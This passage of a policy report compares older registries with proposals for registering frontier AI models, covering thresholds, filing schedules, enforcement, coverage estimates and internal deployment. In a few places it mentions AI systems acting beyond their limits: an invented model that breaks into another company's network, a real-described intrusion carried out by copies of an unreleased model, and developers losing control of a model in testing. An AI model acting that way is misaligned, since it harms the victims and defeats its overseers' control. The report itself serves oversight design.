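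A laboratory that withdraws from the pathogen registry must prove that it has destroyed its listed agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew. A chemical plant can leave the Toxics Release Inventory by using slightly less of a chemical, and the public is then no longer told how much of it the plant releases.

A suspended pathogen laboratory must stop work with its samples but can keep them in secure storage, according to the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*.

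Tying registration to permission can delay work or lead people to abandon it. The evidence for this is clearest in the pathogen and Chinese registries, which link the two most closely. For pathogens, that evidence is mostly interviews and surveys, plus one count of papers per dollar that a surge in funding distorted. New York's law makes a weaker link. A large developer needs a current filing to operate a frontier model in the state, according to the New York State Senate, but officials cannot refuse a filing on the merits.

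### How long the law lasts

A registry can't work without legal authority, but its survival for decades is weak evidence that it works. Sex offender registries have spread and grown despite weak evidence that they reduce reoffending. The chemical security programme had almost unanimous support in the House, yet it lapsed after one senator objected.

Canada's long-gun registry lost its political support while its management was improving. In 2006 the auditor told a parliamentary committee that the firearms centre had made substantial progress on its operations and contracts (House of Commons of Canada, 2006). By then the government had introduced a bill to abolish the registry.

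Continuity helps people learn from the data. EPA could measure the long fall in releases only because it had asked some industries the same questions for 20 years. When the chemical security law lapsed, officials stopped maintaining the records well, and GAO could no longer rely on them. A registry that might be abolished after the next election gives companies a reason to wait before spending on compliance, though nobody has tested whether they do.

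### Why nine cases cannot settle the question

Nine features that a registry either has or lacks can combine in 512 ways, and the nine cases can cover at most nine of these combinations. Six of the cases have a long enough record to study and three cover AI, so they are not a random sample and may differ from registries that nobody has examined.

The registries also combine several features, so their separate effects are hard to identify. If the pathogen registry has made laboratories safer, the cause could be the list, the FBI checks, the inspections or the locks. Canada's registration of rifles came with compulsory licences, and the studies can't separate the effects of the two.

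Most of the older laws followed a shocking event, such as a massacre, a chemical disaster or the murder of a child. That makes it hard to tell whether the law caused any later improvement. Suppose a harm causes ten deaths in an average year but varies by chance between five and fifteen, and legislators act after a year with fifteen. The next year will probably have about ten, so deaths will fall by about a third even if the law does nothing. Studies that compare many places can correct for some of this effect, which is one reason to trust the sex offender research more than a simple before-and-after comparison.

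The harms also differ in how often they occur. Police record thousands of sex offences a year, so a 10% change shows up in the data. Terrorist attacks on chemical plants almost never happen. Work in laboratories registered with the Federal Select Agent Program caused no deaths from 2003 to 2024. That is good news but weak evidence of safety, because even if the true rate were one death every seven years, 21 years without one would occur about one time in twenty.

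### Which registrants frontier developers resemble

Frontier developers look most like large chemical companies. They are few, rich and known to officials, and they have customers who might avoid a supplier that breaks the law. With only a dozen or so companies to write to, officials can follow up every unanswered letter, so coverage should be high.

Accuracy is the greater worry. Under the EU's rules, developers calculate their own training compute, much as chemical sites calculated their own danger distance, and in both cases the result affects how strictly officials regulate them. Developers have far more mathematical expertise than a fertiliser dealer, but they also have more to gain from a low figure.

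Carmakers are the better comparison for incident reports because, like frontier AI developers, they are known companies that control most of the evidence about their own failures. However, a crash is harder to hide than a model's misbehaviour.

If registration brought heavy duties, smaller organisations such as academic laboratories and non-profits might give up training large models, much as some scientists stopped working with listed pathogens. A company that earns billions from its models is unlikely to stop training them because it has to register.

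Chemical companies are a poor comparison for a developer that hides or is based abroad. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A foreign company with no office or customers there may not have to file, and if it does have to, officials would struggle to collect a fine. Like the owner of an unregistered rifle, such a developer has little to gain by registering and little reason to expect a penalty.

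Hiding is harder for a developer than for a gun owner, though, because a developer needs suppliers for thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A secret developer in a country with a registry would be more like the fertiliser depot in West, which was missing from the federal list but was on the state's. The closest match to the unregistered gun owner is still someone who has downloaded a model's weights, because they need no supplier afterwards.

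## How a registry of frontier models could be built

Hadfield helped write the three main proposals for a registry of frontier models, published in 2023, 2024 and 2026. All three would keep most of each entry confidential and let developers register without first meeting a safety standard. They differ mainly in how much developers must disclose and how officials would enforce registration.

### The three proposals

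*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers fill in a short form for each large model, describing its size, training methods, training data and known abilities. The form would go to a secure government office, but developers would keep the model and data files. The registration threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A developer that gave false information could lose its registration, and using an unregistered model would be illegal.

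They also expected registration to separate companies willing to follow a simple rule from those that might deserve investigation. That could work for a dozen well-known developers, because officials would notice if one had not registered. It would work less well for smaller companies, which may not know the rules, just as many chemical plants in Minnesota did not know theirs.

McKernon and colleagues expanded the form to cover eleven kinds of information and added margins of error and rules for updating entries. They proposed fining developers a share of annual turnover, but relied mainly on requiring customers to check that a model is registered. Hadfield's 2026 article extends this requirement into a way to withdraw a dangerous model from the market.

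In 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law that would require much more. Under its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers would publish safety plans that meet government standards, file confidential reports every quarter and admit government examiners.

### Registering the developer, the model or the training run

Developers are the easiest to register because there are few of them, and the older registries had the best coverage when officials already knew who should be on the list. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) gives another reason to focus on developers. The most advanced systems get their abilities from a combination of models, the software around them and computing power, so an entry for one model can be misleading.

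Models are hard to register because developers make so many versions. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI announced it, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty by 2024. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a whole family and give full details only for its most capable versions. China also registers families, and its officials learn little about new versions. To avoid this, McKernon and colleagues would require a complete new submission when a version exceeds the family's previous best by about 20 per cent in size, compute or training data.

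Developers could get round this rule. If each new version used 15 per cent more compute than the last, compute would double after five versions without a full submission. Comparing each version with the last complete entry would prevent this.

If developers had to register training runs, officials would learn about a model before it exists, even if the developer never releases it. The 2023 US federal reporting duty covered planned runs, but the reports were secret, so there is no evidence of how well this worked. A sensible design might have one entry for each developer, with its training runs and model families listed underneath. Evidence from older registries supports starting with developers, but the value of also listing runs and model families is a guess.

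### The threshold and how it changes

McKernon and colleagues would register any model that passes 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), or 10^12 weights in use at once. For models trained mainly on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, or shown to make such weapons easier to develop, the compute threshold drops to 10^23 operations. Several thresholds are harder to avoid than one, because a developer that cuts its compute may still use as much data.

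Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, then two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

A threshold meant to catch a particular level of ability should fall over time. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise, because training gets cheaper and more companies will pass a fixed threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Its proposal would cover only developers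 that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

EPA's inventory shows the value of asking the same questions for decades, so officials who raise an AI threshold could keep collecting a few basic figures from developers above the old threshold. None of the older registries shows how often to move a threshold.

### When to file

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before its public release. They argue that earlier filings would be less accurate and would burden developers with paperwork for models they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its developer loses control of it during testing, and think governments should eventually see models during development.

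*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run. These runs are expensive and take a lot of planning, so a short notice would add little work. Developers could file this notice at the start and a full entry before release. How much warning officials need is unknown.

Developers would then have to keep their entries current. McKernon and colleagues consider quarterly updates too burdensome, so they would have developers confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Companies in China have to refile only after a change and almost never do, which supports requiring updates on a fixed schedule.

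### What an entry would contain

The first two columns below follow McKernon and colleagues. The third suggests how officials could check each item.

| Information | What the developer would report | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total, including later fine-tuning, within 10% of an independent assessment | Cloud company's records |
| Weights | Total number, within 10%, and the number in use at once | Inspection of the model |
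| Training data | Amount, within 5%, and types, but not where the data came from | Developer's own logs |
| Design | General type and number of layers, without exact settings | Inspection of the model |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and the name of any cloud company | Cloud company; chip sellers |
| Tests | Methods and results of tests the developer has already run | Officials repeat some of the tests |
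| Security | How the developer protects its weights, code and data | Inspection on site |
| Monitoring after release | What the developer tracks and what would trigger a response | Incident reports |

The 10 per cent margin means that a developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 operations could report 0.95 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. Requiring an entry from anyone who reports more than 0.9 × 10^26 would fix this.

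Some distances in the chemical security registry were wrong, which suggests that an AI registry should collect raw figures as well as totals. Its operator could ask developers how many chips they used, of what type and for how long, and calculate the compute from their answers.

### Who can read the entries

Customers can check a model's registration only if part of the registry is public. McKernon and colleagues would let anyone look up whether a developer has registered a model, and would keep everything else confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also publish every developer's safety plan in a public catalogue.

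The evidence for publishing more is strongest where readers can act on what they learn, as water customers could when their supplier broke a rule. Readers may be able to act on a safety plan, since campaigners have already compared OpenAI's promises with its conduct, but they probably can't act on compute figures.

### Fines, buyers' checks and suspension

A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company. At 4 per cent, the maximum under the EU's data protection law, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay up to $20 million, about 55 times a full year of New York's daily fines. But a start-up with $1 million in revenue would pay only $40,000, however powerful its model. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by setting the maximum at a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is higher.

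To support their proposal, McKernon and colleagues cite large penalties from other fields, such as Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty for cheating on emissions tests. These penalties were for serious misconduct, so they provide little evidence about whether large fines make companies register.

Customers could meet their duty by checking a public database in which each registered model has a number. The developer of a registered model would also get a digital certificate, similar to the one a web browser uses to check that a site is genuine. A bank would look up a model's number before signing a contract, and would risk a fine for using an unregistered model above the threshold. Developers of smaller models would have to assure customers that theirs are exempt. McKernon and colleagues would focus enforcement on businesses, and suggest 6 to 12 months' notice so that customers can learn the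 rules.

Hadfield's method of suspending a model relies on repeating this check, perhaps with every request. But if the registry's computers failed, a strict check would stop every product that used a registered model. Storing the last answer for an hour would keep products running through a short failure and delay a suspension by an hour at most. Hospitals and other essential users might need longer to switch to another model.

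Sellers can enforce registration, as Canadian gun shops and Chinese app stores do, but no registry has tested whether officials can shut down a widely used product within hours by acting through its customers.

### Linking entries to incident reports

McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to a separate incident database. If every incident report gave the model's registration number, officials could find other models in the same family and warn their users. A mistyped number could break the link, as it can in crash reports.

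New York could not link incident reports to models, because its registry lists developers and not their models. Even in a registry that listed models, such links would be useful only if the legal definition of an incident was broad enough to produce reports.

### One model from training to withdrawal

In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield rents 40,000 chips from a cloud company. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second.

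| Month | Event | What Larkfield files | What officials compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training starts | Planned compute (2 × 10^26 operations), dates and cloud company | Cloud company's booking record |
| 5 | Training ends | Chips, hours and total compute | Cloud bill and logs of how hard the chips worked |
| 6 | Staff start using the model | What they use it for, and the safeguards | Confidential reports from employees |
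| 8 | Release | Full entry, including test results | Officials' own repeat of some tests |
| 12 | New version with 15% more compute | Name of the version and a half-yearly update | Cloud bill |
| 15 | The model breaks into another company's network | Incident report with the registration number | The victim's account |
| 15 | Officials suspend the model | Plan to fix the fault | Test purchases from companies that resell the model |
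| 20 | Larkfield withdraws the model | Where every copy of the weights is | Cloud storage records |

Officials can calculate an upper limit on the compute from the cloud company's record. Larkfield has booked chips that can together do 4 × 10^19 operations a second for 120 days, or about 10 million seconds. At full speed they would do about 4.1 × 10^26 operations. Chips often wait for data, so suppose the logs show them working at half speed. They would then do about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, close to what Larkfield planned. If Larkfield had declared 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold, that figure would imply that the chips worked at only 22 per cent of full speed, and officials would have reason to ask why.

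This check is weaker for a developer with its own data centre. Chip sellers can report how many chips they delivered, but not how the buyer used them. A developer could also spread its training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore recommends registering computing clusters that exceed a certain speed, memory size or both. McKernon and colleagues would not collect the locations of data centres, because a leaked list could help saboteurs. Officials could instead ask the cloud company for one customer's total when they need it.

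Withdrawal is the hardest step to verify. Like a laboratory leaving the pathogen registry, Larkfield could account for its known copies of the weights, but nobody could prove there were no others.

### Estimating coverage from two lists

Officials could estimate the total number of frontier models from the overlap between the registry and an independent list, which might come from cloud companies' records. The same method gave a rough total for Alabama's ammonium nitrate sites. If the registry has 18 models, the independent list has 20, and 15 are on both, the estimated total is 24 (18 × 20 ÷ 15).

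The registry contains 18 models, including 15 of the 20 on the independent list, or 75 per cent. If it also contains 75 per cent of all models, there are 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 in total. The two lists together contain 23 different models, so the estimate implies that one model is on neither.

As in Alabama, the estimate is reliable only if the two lists are unrelated. That is doubtful for AI, because a famous chatbot will probably be on both lists and a secret project on neither. If six more models were on neither list, the true total would be 30 and coverage 60 per cent, but the estimate would still be 75 per cent.

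Missed matches push the estimate the other way. They can occur when a developer trains a model under a code name and sells it under another name. If officials missed two of the 15 matches for this reason, they would estimate about 28 models in total and 65 per cent coverage. The independent list may also contain models that need not register. If two of its five unregistered models were below the threshold, the correct coverage estimate would be 83 per cent.

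Small numbers make the result less certain. One match more or fewer changes the estimate from 75 per cent to 80 or 70.

Officials must also calculate coverage before they use the second list to find missing entries. If they first made the developers of the five missing models register, the registry would contain all 20 models on that list, and the calculation would give 100 per cent coverage even though a model on neither list would still be missing. To check coverage again later, they would need a new list.

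### What to measure before the registry opens

Researchers could not judge the effect of EPA's inventory because they lacked figures from before it began. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January, so there is little time to collect baseline figures for them. Researchers can reconstruct some information later from published documents, but much less about models that companies use in-house.

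Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a registry works, but officials could record when they first learn of each new model. If they learn of most models on release day without the registry and three months before release with it, the registry has given them time to act. They could also count incidents that hurt nobody, using one definition throughout and relying on sources outside the registry, such as the people affected and security companies. Otherwise a rise in reports could mean only that developers were reporting more.

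To detect avoidance, researchers need to count, before the law takes effect, how many models fall just below the threshold. If 4 of 40 new models use between half the threshold and the threshold, and a year later 12 of 40 do, some developers may be staying below it deliberately, although more efficient training could also explain the increase. To detect chilling effects, researchers could count the universities and small companies that train large models, and measure the time from the end of training to release.

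Officials could also run an experiment by choosing at random which entries to check in the first year, then comparing the errors in the next updates of checked and unchecked entries. With only 24 models, the experiment could detect only a very large effect. If 6 of 12 unchecked entries and 1 of 12 checked ones contained errors, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

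### Burden and trade secrets

Critics may object that registration would slow developers down. NHTSA's estimates for crash reports imply a cost of about $125 per hour of work. At that rate, registering a model would cost $125,000 if it took 1,000 hours, a hypothetical figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, and $125,000 is about 0.1 per cent of that minimum.

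The larger risk is that officials would demand new tests or take months to accept an entry, as happened when the United States registered pathogens and China registered chatbots. McKernon and colleagues try to prevent this by asking only for information that developers already have. Their plan would still be harder on a small laboratory than on a large company.

Developers also fear that rivals could learn how they train their models. Hadfield points out that tax offices handle commercial secrets, but a description of a new training method could be worth far more to a rival than a tax return. McKernon and colleagues therefore leave out exact designs and the sources of training data. This protects most of the valuable secrets but makes it harder for officials to understand why one model is more capable than another.

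### Theft of the database

McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments have often failed to protect sensitive information. In 2015 attackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Intruders also broke into the chemical security programme's reporting system. A registry that described how each developer protects its weights could help a thief choose a target.

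The best way to protect the registry's data is to store less of it. Inspectors could read security plans at the developer's offices and record only that they had done so. The registry could delete details of a model once the developer had withdrawn it and any investigation had ended. Compute totals and test results would still be worth stealing, but would do less damage than security plans if they leaked.

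### Foreign and open-weight developers

Hadfield would require foreign developers to register before they could sell to businesses in the country. This should work for companies that want those customers, but it would not reach a developer that publishes its weights for free and doesn't need to sell anything there.

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so the registry would have to cover them. Hadfield considered them too small to count as frontier models when she wrote. Registration before release matters more for these models, because officials cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

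If a foreign developer refused to register, a strict ban on unregistered models would prevent law-abiding companies from using its model. A registry could instead let the company that hosts the model register it. China requires this of companies that offer downloaded models to the public. The host could report its own safeguards and customers but might not know how much compute the original developer used. Individuals running the model on their own machines would still not be covered.

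### Models that developers use only in-house

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 would not cover a model that its developer never releases. That gap is harder to justify after the Hugging Face intrusion, which was carried out mostly by copies of an unreleased model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply the same safety duties to models in internal use. Developers would file quarterly reports focused on how far AI has taken over their own research, and would have four business days to report an important change. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of information to disclose about these models: their abilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and who is in charge of them.

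Officials could check some of this by testing the model, but only if they knew it existed. They would know if the developer sent them a notice at the start of training. If a developer failed to do so, protected reports from employees might reveal it.

### Registration as a step towards licensing

Opponents of licensing have reason to be wary of registration, because some of its supporters describe it as a first step. Hadfield and colleagues called it an important foundation for licensing if the public later sees a need. McKernon and colleagues list licences and pauses in development among the things their registry would make possible, though they deny that it is a way to bring in excessive regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a path from notifying the government of a training run, to assessing its risks, to needing permission for it. Chinese officials turned a filing duty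 into something close to a licence without a new law.

Legislators could limit officials' power to use a registry to block models. The law could say that a complete entry takes effect as soon as the office receives it, so officials could not block a model by delaying their reply. Suspension could require a court's approval. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an emergency order to halt a model would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A later legislature could remove these limits, but it would have to change the law openly.

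Governments could still control releases without a registry. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration regularly prevents developers from releasing frontier models, using unspecified criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. If officials are already blocking releases in this way, a registry with written limits could give developers more protection.
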